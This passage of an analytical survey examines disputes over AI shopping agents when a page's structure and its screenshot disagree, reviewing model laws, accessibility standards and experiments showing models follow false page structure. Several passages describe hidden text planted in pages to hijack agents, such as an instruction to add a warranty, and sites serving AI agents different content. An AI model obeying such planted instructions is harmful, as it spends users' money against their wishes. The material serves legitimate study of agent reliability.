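Virginia's tests concern what the seller made available, but a dispute may also depend on whose action a click was. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Countries can consider the text when they write their own legislation, but it is not itself a law.

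Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated system's actions are attributed. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone does not change this. So if a user uses an agent to buy something, the order is normally the user's, even if the model relied on an old price.

The guide separates attribution from liability, so attributing the order to the user doesn't determine whether the user can recover money from the agent's builder. The model law leaves any such claim to other law.

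The drafters also considered a rule for deciding what someone intended or knew when an automated system acted for them. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation. The drafters left the question to judges, so in the order page example it is still open whether the user "knew" the total was £48 because the agent's software had taken a screenshot of it.

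Article 8, an optional provision, prevents the other party from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. A user might meet the first condition by showing that the agent had a £40 limit and no reason to exceed it. The second would be difficult to prove, because a shop that displayed £48 would not normally know about the limit.

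The result could change if the shop caused the conflict. If it deliberately hid text telling agents to add a £10 warranty, it would know that the users had not asked for one. The case is less clear if the shop forgot to update an old price in an aria-label, because the user would have to show that the shop should have realised what would happen. The guide confirms that Article 8 can cover programming errors and interference by third parties. But if an attacker put the hidden text on the page without the shop's knowledge, the user could still fail the second half of the test.

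The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation, adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. Its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), an account of a presentation of the rules, explains that Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The institute describes this as a safeguard against malfunctions and overreach. An order above the user's stated limit seems likely to qualify.

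Protecting the buyer burdens the shop, which may have displayed the right price throughout. Sophia Tang, a law professor who commented at the same event, worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Tang and Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some duties could discourage innovation.

Under Article 6 of the institute's rules, suppliers must have the consumer confirm actions, give them a chance to object, or let them opt out entirely. A confirmation screen showing the current total could prevent the mistake on the order page, but if it repeated the model's £38, the user would approve the order based on the same outdated figure.

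Neither set of rules settles what "unexpected" means. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, note that it has no uniform definition. Their working draft, which the institute had not adopted, offers contract terms that businesses could use while they wait for legislation. Suppose a business sends an agent to a wholesaler's site with a £40 limit, and the agent places a £48 order. The draft has three optional definitions:

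- An action is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract. The £48 order would qualify if the contract included the £40 limit.
- An action is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the kind of system and its purpose. They could argue about whether such systems are known to use old prices.
- An action is unexpected if it departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. The £48 order would qualify if the buyer had set the limit that way.

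Some versions of the draft also require the buyer to give prompt notice that it doesn't want to be bound. A buyer who never checks the agent's purchases could lose that protection.

### Information for agents, and tricks aimed at them

A shop that has to inform its customers also needs to know whether it is enough for an agent to receive the information. UNCITRAL considered a disclosure rule for the model law but left the subject to other laws, such as consumer protection rules. According to the guide, a law might require information such as operation logs, but the parties may be unable to get information about a system that someone else runs.

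The European Law Institute's 2023 interim report *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* argues that duties to inform consumers before a contract should still apply when consumers use automated systems. That position does not settle whether the information must be visible on a screen or readable by the agent.

Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, argues that much of EU consumer law assumes a person clicking through a graphical interface. For example, a customer must explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, usually by clicking a suitably labelled button. It is unclear whether an agent can do this for the customer or the customer must confirm separately. An agent that buys directly through a shop's software interface doesn't see the button.

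Busch raises the possibility of equivalent requirements for shops' programming interfaces, such as a way for software to withdraw from a contract alongside the withdrawal button for people. This would help an agent that uses such an interface, but it would do less for a browser agent, which still works through pages made for people and relies on whatever version of them its software captures.

Busch also questions whether the EU's rules on misleading practices and manipulative design, which were meant to protect human consumers, will still work when an agent makes the transaction. Busch expects agents to be less vulnerable than people to some tricks, such as emotional messages and countdown timers, although the evidence is inconclusive. But an altered image that looks normal to a person can mislead a model, and hidden instructions can hijack an agent.

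The European Law Institute's project considered early on how to protect digital assistants from manipulation. Twigg-Flesner (2023), in *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law*, presented a draft principle that would do this, along with a proposed ban on interfaces that block the assistants. If the law considered only what a person could perceive, a shop that hid an instruction in its page could argue that the page was honest because no person could see the instruction. A rule protecting the assistant would also make the shop responsible for what it put in the page structure.

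Hidden text isn't always deceptive, however. Aria-labels, for example, name icons for screen readers, and removing them would make the page worse. A sensible rule would have to separate content that describes the page from content meant to make an agent act against its user, even though both can appear in the model's input as a line of text that isn't in the screenshot.

### When the two versions are supposed to match

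Web accessibility standards address one type of mismatch more directly. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), require that if a control has a visible text label, its accessible name must contain that text (success criterion 2.5.3, "Label in Name").

This helps people who control a computer by voice. Someone who sees a button marked "Place order" will naturally say "click Place order". If the button's accessible name is still "Save basket", the software may not find it. The developer can fix this by including the visible words in the accessible name.

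The criterion treats this disagreement as a defect in the website, so the site, not the user, was responsible for making the visible label and the accessible name agree. It checks the accessible name against the visible label, which supports using the screen to decide what the button was. The question of which viewer to use remains, because a blind user may have relied on the wrong name before anyone corrected it.

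WCAG 2.5.3 requires a control's accessible name to contain its visible text, but the name can include other text too. A button labelled "Place order" could have the accessible name "Place order for £38" and still satisfy the criterion after the total rose to £48. The criterion doesn't cover a stale copy of the total itself, because the total is not a control. It also doesn't cover icons with no visible text.

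A failure under WCAG is evidence that the developer made a mistake, but it doesn't show that a particular agent acted badly. A structure-based agent that received only "Save basket" had no visible label to compare it with. Developers are legally required to follow WCAG, a technical standard, only where legislation or another binding rule adopts it.

### Choosing a version in advance

Some documents have a human-readable version and a machine-readable version, and a rule can set which one takes precedence if they differ. Germany's finance ministry gives precedence to the XML in a hybrid invoice, while Georgia's legislature chose the text voters can read on a printed ballot. The two choices reflect how people use the documents. A business processes an invoice with accounting software and can ask the supplier for a correction. A voter has to check the ballot before casting it. Since the ballot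 is secret, election officials can't later ask the voter which version was right.

A precedence rule also has to match the version that machines read. Germany's rule does, because accounting software processes the XML, but Georgia's scanners typically still read the QR code, so its rule doesn't yet. Declaring the screen authoritative for AI agents would cause a similar problem, because agents that read the page structure would keep acting on the version that doesn't count unless builders gave them a way to check the screen.

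Web pages are harder to divide into two versions than invoices or ballots. An invoice's picture and XML should describe the same transaction, and neither changes after the supplier sends it. Much of the DOM was never meant to copy the screen, and it can change while the agent is reading. A rule that always favors the DOM, or always favors the screen, could therefore settle a dispute about a price but make no sense for the rest of the page.

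UNCITRAL's model law doesn't give a general rule for which version takes precedence either. Under Article 6, a contract can be valid even if its terms are in computer code or depend on information that keeps changing, such as a market price. But its guide notes that code often just carries out terms written elsewhere, and leaves the interpretation of those terms to other law. So a price in a shop page's code shouldn't be preferred to the one on the screen just because it is in code.

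Businesses that deal with each other regularly could agree by contract which version counts, for example that a data feed takes precedence over the web page. An online shop could put the same clause in its terms of service, but in the US it would first have to give customers adequate notice of those terms. If the clause was in small grey type away from the "Place order" button, the shop could lose in court for inadequate notice, as JustAnswer did.

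## Studies of live pages and of what people notice on them

Choosing which version takes precedence matters more if the screen and the page structure often differ. A reviewer who applies the perceptual standard also has to know what a person would have seen, which depends on eyesight and attention as well as on the page. Researchers have collected evidence on how often screen and structure differ and on what people notice, though mostly for other purposes, such as cleaning training data or checking websites for accessibility.

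### Phantom elements in Android apps

*Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, Baechler and colleagues, 2022) compared Android screens with their view hierarchies, the app equivalent of a web page's DOM. Fifteen workers labeled 59,555 screens from Rico, a public collection of about 72,000 screenshots and hierarchies. The workers saw each screenshot with an outline for every element in the hierarchy. They gave each element a type, such as button or image, or flagged it as invalid if nothing in the screenshot properly matched its outline. They flagged at least one element on 22,273 screens, or 37.4% of those they labeled.

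The researchers named the dataset CLAY and reported about one invalid element for every eight valid ones. Zhang and colleagues, who later used CLAY to test AI models, report that 10.6% of its elements are invalid. The dataset has about 23 elements per screen, so the affected screens had six or seven invalid ones each on average. The mismatches therefore seem to come in groups, as they would if a dialog opened over a screen full of buttons.

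The 10.6% includes some elements that a person could see, because the workers also flagged elements whose outlines had shifted and covered only part of the object, and buttons that had turned grey in the background. A person can tell that a grey button won't respond. But software had removed the easiest cases before the workers started, including empty containers and elements that Android marked as invisible, so the original hierarchies must have contained more elements with no counterpart on the screen.

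The flags also contain some mistakes. Other labellers checked a 3.1% sample and found 98.8% of the labels correct, but Zhang and colleagues still considered the flags too noisy to use directly. They scored models only on elements that human checkers unanimously agreed were missing from the screen.

CLAY also covers only phantom elements, which are in the hierarchy but not visible on the screen. The workers started from the hierarchy, so they couldn't record visible elements that were missing from it, and they didn't check whether an element's text matched the words on the screen. A phantom button could lead an agent to press something that no longer responds, but that is a different problem from the screenshot and the page structure giving different totals. Rico dates from 2017, so CLAY is good evidence that phantom elements were common in Android apps then, but not of how common they are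 now. For websites, Zhang and colleagues collected 225 disagreements from 38 live sites, but they were looking for disagreements, so the figure doesn't show how often they occur.

### Missing labels and wrong labels

In its yearly survey, the accessibility organisation WebAIM (2025) ran an automated check on the home pages of a million popular websites. The check examined the DOM after scripts and styles had run and detected an average of 51 accessibility errors per page. The average rose to 56.1 in 2026, according to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility*.

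Several of the most common errors cause the screen and the page structure to contain different information. The 2025 figures in this table come directly from WebAIM, and the 2026 figures come from *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, in which the web company Agiledrop summarizes the new survey.

| Error | Home pages with it, 2025 | Home pages with it, 2026 | What it does |
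|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% | The structure has the text, but it is harder to read on the screen |
| Image with no alternative text | 55.5% | 53.1% | The screen has a picture, but the structure has no description of it |
| Form field with no label | 48.2% | 51% | The screen has a field, but the structure has no name for it |
| Empty link | 45.4% | 46.3% | The link may show an icon, but the structure has no text for it |
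| Empty button | 29.6% | 30.6% | The button may show an icon, but the structure has no text for it |

WebAIM found in 2025 that 34.2% of form fields lacked a proper label. A sighted person can often tell what a field is for from the words beside it. A structure-based agent may receive the same words as separate text but has to guess that they belong to the field. If it guesses wrong on a checkout page, it could enter a discount code in the postcode field.

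Shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors per page, the most of any category WebAIM listed in 2025. But the survey covers only home pages, and a shop's checkout may have fewer errors or more.

All of these errors except low contrast are gaps in the structure. A gap is easier for an agent to handle than a false label, because a button with no name gives the agent a reason to take a screenshot. But if a button that reads "Place order" on screen has the accessible name "Save basket", nothing in the structure looks wrong.

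The survey doesn't report how often a label is present but false. The closest figure is for alternative text that is questionable or repetitive, such as a file name, the word "image", or a copy of the text next to it. WebAIM first put this at 13.4% of the images that had alternative text, and later at 11%. Most of these descriptions would be useless to an agent, but they wouldn't contradict the picture.

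Automated checks also miss many problems. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter of a yearly report on the state of the web, cites a comparison in which every popular testing tool detected less than half of the accessibility errors. Judging whether a label is true often takes a person who understands the page, so software probably tends to miss false labels.

Developers are also adding more labels that could go wrong. The average home page in WebAIM's 2025 survey had 25 attributes that set or point to a label or description for assistive software, and their use had grown by 28% in a year. They belong to a larger family called ARIA, whose use grew by another 27% by 2026, according to Matthias Ott's *this still not for everyone*. Pages that used ARIA had 57 errors on average in 2025, compared with 27 for pages that didn't. WebAIM cautions that ARIA may not be the cause, because pages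 that use it are also more complex.

### When the site sends the agent a different page

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested whether websites send AI agents different pages from those they send human visitors. Reviewers who compare an agent's screenshot with its page structure usually assume that a human would have received the same page. When a program requests a page, it identifies itself in a short text called the User-Agent string. The researchers requested pages under 15 names, including ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and a research bot that no site would recognise, and compared each result with what the same program received when it identified itself as Chrome. Because only the name changed, they could attribute differences to it after allowing for pages that change on their own.

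To measure those ordinary changes, the researchers requested every page as Chrome three times within a minute or two. Chrome visits would have differed on 7.2% of sites in a simple comparison, because of things like rotating headlines and adverts. They therefore counted a page as altered only if it differed by more than its usual variation. With this correction, the extra Chrome visit looked altered on 0.9% of sites.

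In October 2026, the researchers ran the test on 4,705 popular sites. Between 3.2 and 4.6% of the sites altered their content for a program with an AI name, and 2.9% did so for the unknown bot. Most of the alteration therefore comes from how sites treat bots in general, and the AI name accounts for between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points. Sites altered pages slightly more often for programs identified as Google's or Microsoft's search crawler. In a smaller sample tested over a home internet connection, the rates were 2.0 to 2.9% for AI names and 1.6% for the unknown bot.

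Refusals were much more common. Between 17.7% and 27.8% of sites refused a program with an AI name, while 5.7% refused the unknown bot. Many of the sites that refused AI names seem to have been rejecting impostors. When the researchers used Anthropic's real page-fetching service to request 180 pages that their imitation of it had been denied, they received 77% of them.

Chen and colleagues also ran an automated search for text addressed to AI systems, such as instructions to an assistant. They found it on 77 sites, 76 of which sent the same text to ordinary browsers. A person might still not have seen it, since the text could be hidden, but a reviewer can usually find such text without pretending to be an agent.

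A manual search found four exceptions, all sites that gave AI systems text missing from their browser version. One of them, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to programs with AI names, but not in the page it sent to browsers or to a program using the name of Google's crawler.

An agent's screenshot may therefore not show what a human visitor would have been sent. Suppose a shop leaves the delivery charge out of the page it sends to AI agents. The agent's screenshot and accessibility tree both show a total of £38, while a customer's browser shows £48. Comparing the agent's two records wouldn't reveal the omission, because they agree. To apply the perceptual standard, but not the input standard, the reviewer would need a copy of the page that an ordinary browser received at about the same time, and preferably two copies, in case the total was changing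 anyway.

This is mainly a concern for agents that identify themselves. An agent that works inside the user's own browser usually presents that browser's name, so a site has less evidence that an agent is visiting. Sites can still recognise automated software in other ways. About 13% of the sites that served a full Chrome browser refused a version that ran without a window, even though it used Chrome's name.

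The study provides little evidence about how often shops quote agents a different total at checkout. Its figures describe how often popular sites change the content of their public pages. The researchers left out login, cart and search pages, and their software compared only text. It flagged a page only when enough text was new or changed, so it could miss a change to a single price.

### Government portals by page source and by sight

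An agent may be able to finish its task using either the screen or the page structure, even if the two differ. In *RADAR*, a World Bank study, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) sent structure-based and screenshot-only agents to government websites in 166 countries. The agents had to find out how to get a birth certificate and go as far as they could without logging in. Each agent then scored the website from 0 to 10 for how easily it could find and reach the service.

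The two methods scored about the same overall. Scores were higher by sight in 82 countries and by page structure in 83, with one tie, and the average difference was 0.06 points. Some countries had large gaps, such as Israel and Peru, which scored much higher by sight, and Estonia and New Zealand, which scored higher by structure. The researchers explain that agents reading structure struggle with pages that rely heavily on scripts, while agents working from screenshots struggle with unclear layouts and low contrast.

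The reasonably configured agent standard might require a builder to justify choosing an input that was clearly worse for ordinary tasks. The results don't support such a requirement for finding information on government sites. They may not apply to purchases, where a single wrong figure can matter more than whether the agent reaches the right page.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the page with the effects of the tools, because the researchers used four models to read structure and three to read screenshots, with different software for each. The models often disagreed about the same country, especially when they worked from screenshots. The agents graded the websites themselves, and in early trials they gave 9s and 10s even when their logs recorded serious trouble. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to require evidence and had another model check the logs.

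No people attempted the same task, so the scores can't show what a reasonable viewer would have found. If the model scored low by sight, the page may have confused everyone, or the model may just have read it badly.

### What people can read and what they notice

An exact copy of the page a person received doesn't prove what that person saw. Courts look at the size, colour, contrast and position of a notice, but the large surveys of live pages mostly measure contrast, because software can calculate it. WCAG sets a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, or 3 to 1 for large text. HTTP Archive found that only 31% of mobile sites met the contrast requirements in 2025, and WebAIM found an average of 29.6 pieces of low-contrast text per home page that year.

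The contrast minimum is there partly for people with poor eyesight, and many others can read text that narrowly fails it, so not all of this text should be treated as unseen. If failing the contrast test were enough to excuse an agent for missing text, most home pages would contain something that no reasonable viewer had to notice. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that people will notice the text either, because a high-contrast notice can still be in the wrong place, like the one on JustAnswer's landing page.

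What people notice also depends on viewing conditions. HTTP Archive notes that contrast is especially important for older people and anyone reading in bright sunlight. A reviewer studying a screenshot on a large monitor may easily read a pale grey delivery charge that the user would have missed on a phone outdoors. Zooming in isn't always possible, since 19% of mobile sites restrict it. The reviewer should therefore view the page at the size the user would have seen.

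Tests with people can measure more than contrast, but the result depends on what the researchers ask them to do. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, two people judged what each of 735 test cases showed, using only screenshots, and agreed on 88% of them. The researchers had marked part of the screen in each case, as the CLAY researchers did with outlines. This kind of test shows what a careful person can make out when told where to look, which is an upper limit on what an ordinary user would notice.

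People who get no such help can miss text completely. In *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), none of the 195 participants spontaneously noticed faint text that was present in the screenshot. So the perceptual standard can't treat everything in a screenshot as seen, even for a screenshot-only agent. An agent that acts on such text has used its input, but its user probably wouldn't have known the text was there. The result doesn't show how often people miss ordinary small print, which is usually easier to see.

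A third approach is to test what people remember. *Bolder is Better* (2021) reports an online experiment in which participants tried a fictitious fitness-tracking app and then had to recall the privacy information in it. Some participants could reach the privacy notices only by clicking, some saw them on a separate screen, and others saw them within the app's normal screens. The notices described either privacy-friendly or intrusive practices.

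Because different people saw different versions, this design is useful for comparing two page layouts, and can show whether moving a notice makes people more likely to remember it. But someone might read a notice, decide that it doesn't matter and forget it a minute later, so a memory test can miss things that people noticed. People trying out an invented app also have less at stake than someone about to pay, so they have less reason to check the total. Eye tracking doesn't rely on memory because it records where people look, but a person can look straight at a figure without taking it in.

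A reviewer with a doubtful case could run a small test of this kind. For the order page, the reviewer would give several people the £40 limit and show them the page as it appeared, with the total changing from £38 to £48 at its original speed. After they had decided whether to buy, the reviewer would ask what total they had seen. This would be more informative than asking a colleague whether the figure is visible in a still image, because the participants would have the same task and the same amount of time as the user.

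The test can measure how many people notice the change, but the reviewer would still have to decide how much care to expect of them. Suppose six people out of ten noticed the new total. The reasonable viewer could be one of the six, if people should check a price just before they pay, or one of the four, if the page changed too late to expect anyone to react.

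## Experiments on agents that receive both the screenshot and the structure

Zhang and colleagues gave AI models a similar test in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (July 2026; GUI stands for graphical user interface). They showed the models a screenshot and a page structure that disagreed, then asked what the page said. The results matter most for hybrid agents.

### How the test worked

Zhang and colleagues built 735 test cases from real web, phone and desktop screens. Each case had a question about one item and two possible answers. The researchers changed one source at a time so they could tell which source an answer came from. In the main condition, they kept the real screenshot and replaced one value in the page structure. On one page, for example, the screenshot showed "Reservations" where the structure now had "Budget Truck". A model that answered "Budget Truck" had followed the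 structure. Each model also answered from the screenshot alone, which showed whether it could read the item.

The researchers edited the structure in 230 cases: 120 with text on web pages, 50 with phone icons and switches, and 60 with desktop toolbar items. Another 225 cases were the disagreements from 38 live websites, which they left unedited. The other 280 cases came from phone screens and tested whether a model would report an element as visible when only the structure contained it, with 30 visible elements as a control.

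The study covered seven models. Three came from OpenAI: gpt-5.4, the older gpt-4o and the small gpt-5.4-nano. The other four have downloadable weights: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-30B, InternVL3-8B and OS-Atlas-7B, which its developers trained to operate interfaces. In these names, "7B" means seven billion parameters.

The study always counted the value on the screen as correct, so it assumed the perceptual standard from the start. The models' instructions named neither source as authoritative. The choice is easy to defend for these cases, because either the researchers had edited the structure to make it wrong or the page had changed since the structure was captured. But the main tests include no page where the structure was right and the screen was out of date, so they can't show that the screen should be authoritative in general. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models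 Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested similar conflicts between pictures and text passages without treating either answer as correct.

### How often the models followed the structure

The structure-following rate is the share of conflicts in which a model reports the structure's value instead of the screen's. A high rate could just mean that the model is bad at reading screenshots. To rule this out, the researchers also calculated the Perception-Fusion Gap, which includes only the cases that a model read correctly from the image alone. It is the share of those cases in which the model followed the conflicting structure when given both the screenshot and the structure.

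For example, gpt-5.4 read about 111 of the 120 pieces of web text correctly from the image. When it also received the false structure, it followed the structure on about 57 of those 111, so its gap was 0.51. It also followed the structure on the nine it had misread, for a total of 66 of 120 and a structure-following rate of 55%. When the structure agreed with the screen, it answered 99% correctly.

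| Model | Web text: structure-following rate | Web text: Perception-Fusion Gap | Phone icons and switches: structure-following rate | Desktop toolbar items: structure-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 55% | 0.51 | 4% | 32% |
| gpt-4o | 72% | 0.69 | 2% | 23% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 61% | 0.58 | 58% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41% | 0.30 | 4% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 77% | 0.73 | 2% | 40% |
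| InternVL3-8B | 79% | 0.76 | 20% | 80% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 51% | 0.48 | 60% | 98% |

The screenshot had some influence. When gpt-5.4 received no image, it gave the structure's value for 94% of the web text. Most models also followed the screenshot for phone icons, even when the structure described them as text. The exceptions were the smallest OpenAI model and OS-Atlas-7B. Zhang and colleagues think that training OS-Atlas-7B to use lists of interface elements also made it rely on them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model. An order total is text, so the web-text columns are the closest match to the order page.

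A model might also have picked an answer because it found that answer more likely, regardless of which source supported it. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested for this by swapping the answers that the image and the text supported. Across four models, a fixed preference for one answer explained 28 to 41% of the pairs, and a test in one direction would have counted all of these as following the text. Zhang and colleagues ran their test in both directions. When they repainted the screen to show the wrong value and left the structure unchanged, gpt-5.4 reported the repainted value only 35% of the time. The model therefore tended to follow the structure in both directions, which a preference for particular answers can't explain.

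### Stale text, labels and ghost elements

In the unedited cases from live websites, the type of disagreement made a large difference. To find stale text, the researchers' software saved a page's DOM, waited for a fixed time and took the screenshot. It also looked for elements whose aria-label or title attribute (the title is the text shown when the mouse is over an element) didn't match their visible text. The researchers scored only the 182 cases in which both annotators could confirm the value on the screen.

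The four open-weight models followed a mismatched label or title at most 8% of the time. They followed stale text much more often: Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 38% of the time, OS-Atlas-7B 45%, Qwen3-VL-30B 76% and InternVL3-8B 88%. The researchers attribute this to the labels mostly describing an element in different words, while a stale snapshot gave a believable old value for the exact item in question.

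The £38 on the order page is this second kind of text. The forgotten aria-label "Save basket" is harder to classify. It is a label, but it misdescribes what the button does, so the low rates for descriptive labels may not apply to it.

The stale-text rates are imprecise because they come from 42 cases on 11 sites. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 75% for InternVL3-8B and 25% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers also chose how long to wait before taking the screenshot, which a working agent's software might not do.

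The ghost elements came from CLAY, and both human checkers confirmed that 114 of the 250 candidates were missing from the screen. From the image alone, InternVL3-8B correctly reported 88 of these 114 as missing. When it also had the structure, it reported 93% of those 88 as visible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did the same for 98% of the elements it had correctly reported as missing, and OS-Atlas-7B for 63%.

Qwen3-VL-30B made this mistake only 2% of the time, even though it was one of the worst models on web text. An agent that handles ghost buttons well may therefore still mishandle conflicting prices. Qwen3-VL-30B is both larger than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from a newer generation, so size may not be the reason it did better on ghost elements.

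### What the models could read

In the crop test, the open-weight models read 91 to 93% of the web text correctly. Limiting the analysis to the cases they read correctly hardly changed the result, so illegible text doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers also blanked out Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representation of the false value in the structure. In 63% of the web-text cases where the model had followed the structure, its answer then switched to the value on the screen. Blanking out the same number of random tokens from the structure changed the answer 3% of the time. The model had apparently processed the image but copied the value from the text. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that other models similarly captured the relevant detail of an image even when their answers followed what language alone would suggest.

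This doesn't have to mean that models are biased towards text. Barua and colleagues gave four small models 2,765 conflicts between an image and a passage, while blurring the image or scrambling the words in steps. They could predict most of the variation in the models' preferences with a simple sum:

preference for the text's answer = prior preference + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

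The evidence terms measure how far each source, on its own, moves the model towards the text's answer, so an image that supports the other answer has a negative value. The weights measure how much the model relies on each source when it has both. On photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text about two-thirds of the weight it gave images. But the text evidence was nearly three times as strong as the image evidence, so the text contributed about twice as much to the answer. On scanned documents, the text evidence was only 1.4 times as strong, and the model slightly favoured the image.

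The text was stronger because it stated the answer, while the model had to work it out from the image. Page structure has the same advantage. The tree might contain "Total: £38" as a line of text, while the model has to find the £48 among everything else in the screenshot. Barua and colleagues did not test web pages, so this advantage is only a possible explanation for Zhang and colleagues' results.

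Relying on the structure can also be right. In another 180 cases, Zhang and colleagues kept the structure correct and blurred the item on the screen until it was unreadable. With only the blurred image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B chose the right answer 54% and 59% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the correct structure as well, they scored 95% and 100%. A rule that always ignored the structure would have lost this improvement. But when the image was blurred and the structure was false, the models repeated the false value in 84% and 92% of cases, since they had nothing to check it against.

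In tests by Barua and colleagues, mild blur was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B switch from the image's answer to the text's answer on scanned documents, where the details are small. Shrinking a screenshot could make a small order total similarly hard to read, so a builder who does this to save money might also make the agent more likely to use an old price from the tree.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong click

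To see whether wrong answers lead to wrong actions, Zhang and colleagues used AndroidWorld, which runs real apps on a simulated phone, and MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks. The model had to click the element with a particular label. It received a screenshot and a numbered list giving each element's text and position. The researchers swapped the correct element's text with another element's in the list, but left the positions and the screenshot unchanged.

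When the element list was wrong, three open-weight models chose the element it pointed to in 80 to 100% of cases. They clicked wrongly or failed to click in 91 to 100% of cases, compared with 5% or less when the list was correct. The researchers carried out 36 of the clicks on a simulated phone, and 25 opened the wrong page.

The models followed the structure more often here than when they only had to answer a question, and the action format explains much of the difference. It is usually hard to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the input. *ComponentBench* (2026), for instance, compares agents that have an accessibility tree and click by element ID with agents that have only a screenshot and click by coordinate, so both things change at once. Zhang and colleagues kept the model, the screens and the input the same and changed only how Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to specify its click:

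| Action format | Followed the structure in a conflict | Error rate in a conflict | Error rate with no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinate | 11% | 50% | 43% |
| Element ID | 64% | 84% | 12% |
| Position in a numbered list | 90% | 95% | 4% |
| Text label | 98% | 100% | 2% |

To click the right button by number, a model that relies on the screenshot has to locate the button on the screen and then find the list entry with that position, even though the entry's text is wrong. In a separate test with 120 pieces of web text, gpt-5.4 never did this. In the 54 cases where it had reported the screen's value correctly, it clicked the wrong element about 14 times and failed to find the target the other 40 times. In the 66 cases where it had relied on the structure, it clicked the wrong element about 43 times. Relying on the screenshot therefore made a wrong click less likely. The need to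 click by number matters for fault, because the builder usually chooses the action format.

Clicking by coordinate looks safer when the screenshot and structure conflict, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed the target 43% of the time with this method even when the two agreed. UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, which specialise in clicking by coordinate, followed the structure in only 2 to 7% of conflicts and were right in 77 to 94% of cases without a conflict.

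Clicking by coordinate didn't protect against invented elements either. When the researchers added an entry to the list for a button that wasn't on the screen, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave coordinates for it 84% of the time, and OS-Atlas-7B did so every time. Here the screen had nothing to click, whereas in the text-swap test it showed the right target somewhere else. An agent that only looks for the best match on the screen could therefore still click on empty space.

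### When the first step is wrong

A mistake would matter less if the agent noticed it on the next page, so the researchers tested this with web tasks of up to six clicks. They swapped the text only at the first step, and every later screenshot and list was correct. Three open-weight models completed 77 to 86% of the tasks without a conflict and 21 to 29% with a conflict at the first step.

When a model followed the structure at the first step, it recovered 41 to 63% of the time in tasks that needed only one click, but at most 3% of the time in tasks that needed two or more. The researchers think this is because the wrong click changes the page and the model continues from there. On a real shopping site, the agent could often go back or empty the basket, so these tasks may exaggerate how permanent an early mistake is. Placing an order is more like the test tasks, because a later screen showing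 £48 doesn't undo the purchase.

Models can also have trouble correcting false statements in their own reasoning. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted a false sentence about an image at the start of a model's written reasoning, using only questions that the model could otherwise answer. Across ten open-weight models, the models answered only 50% of the questions about everyday photographs correctly, even though the image was available throughout. When a text description replaced the image, they answered correctly 86% of the time.

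The models did better on charts, recovering on 74% of questions that only required reading a printed value. An order total is more like a chart value than the colour of a wall in a photograph. Still, this research suggests that if an agent has already written "the total is £38" in its reasoning, a new screenshot won't reliably correct it. Lyu and colleagues also found that prompting models to check the image made them reject true statements, and that training them on examples of recovery worked better.

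### Telling the model which source to trust

A builder who wants the screen to be authoritative can say so in the model's instructions. This worked well when gpt-5.4 only had to answer questions. After Zhang and colleagues told it that the screenshot was authoritative, it switched to the screen's value in 82% of the web-text cases where it had followed the structure, and its Perception-Fusion Gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Putting the image before the structure in the prompt also reduced the structure-following rate, from 55% to 24%. A cue that the structure was stale reduced it to 8%.

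Much of the original gap therefore came from the lack of an instruction about which source counted. This also affects the comparison with people, because the two people who saw both sources were asked to pick the on-screen value. They followed the structure in only 3% of cases. On web text, they followed it 5% of the time, compared with 10% for gpt-5.4 with the instruction and 55% without it. The people judged only 40 pieces of web text, so the difference between 5% and 10% is too small to mean much.

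A similar instruction barely changed what four open-weight models did. They clicked the element named by the false structure in 93 to 98% of the web cases without the instruction, and in 92 to 97% with it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that has to click by list number goes back to the false list, regardless of any instruction about priority. The results for the different action formats fit that explanation, but the good result came from gpt-5.4 answering questions and the bad one from smaller models clicking, so the models may account for some of the difference.

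*ToolGate* (2026) also found that instructions help only partly. In one experiment, a model saw a photograph containing an object, along with text from a supposed detection tool reporting that the object wasn't there. The model's probability of answering that the object was visible fell to 0.14. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised that probability only to 0.46.

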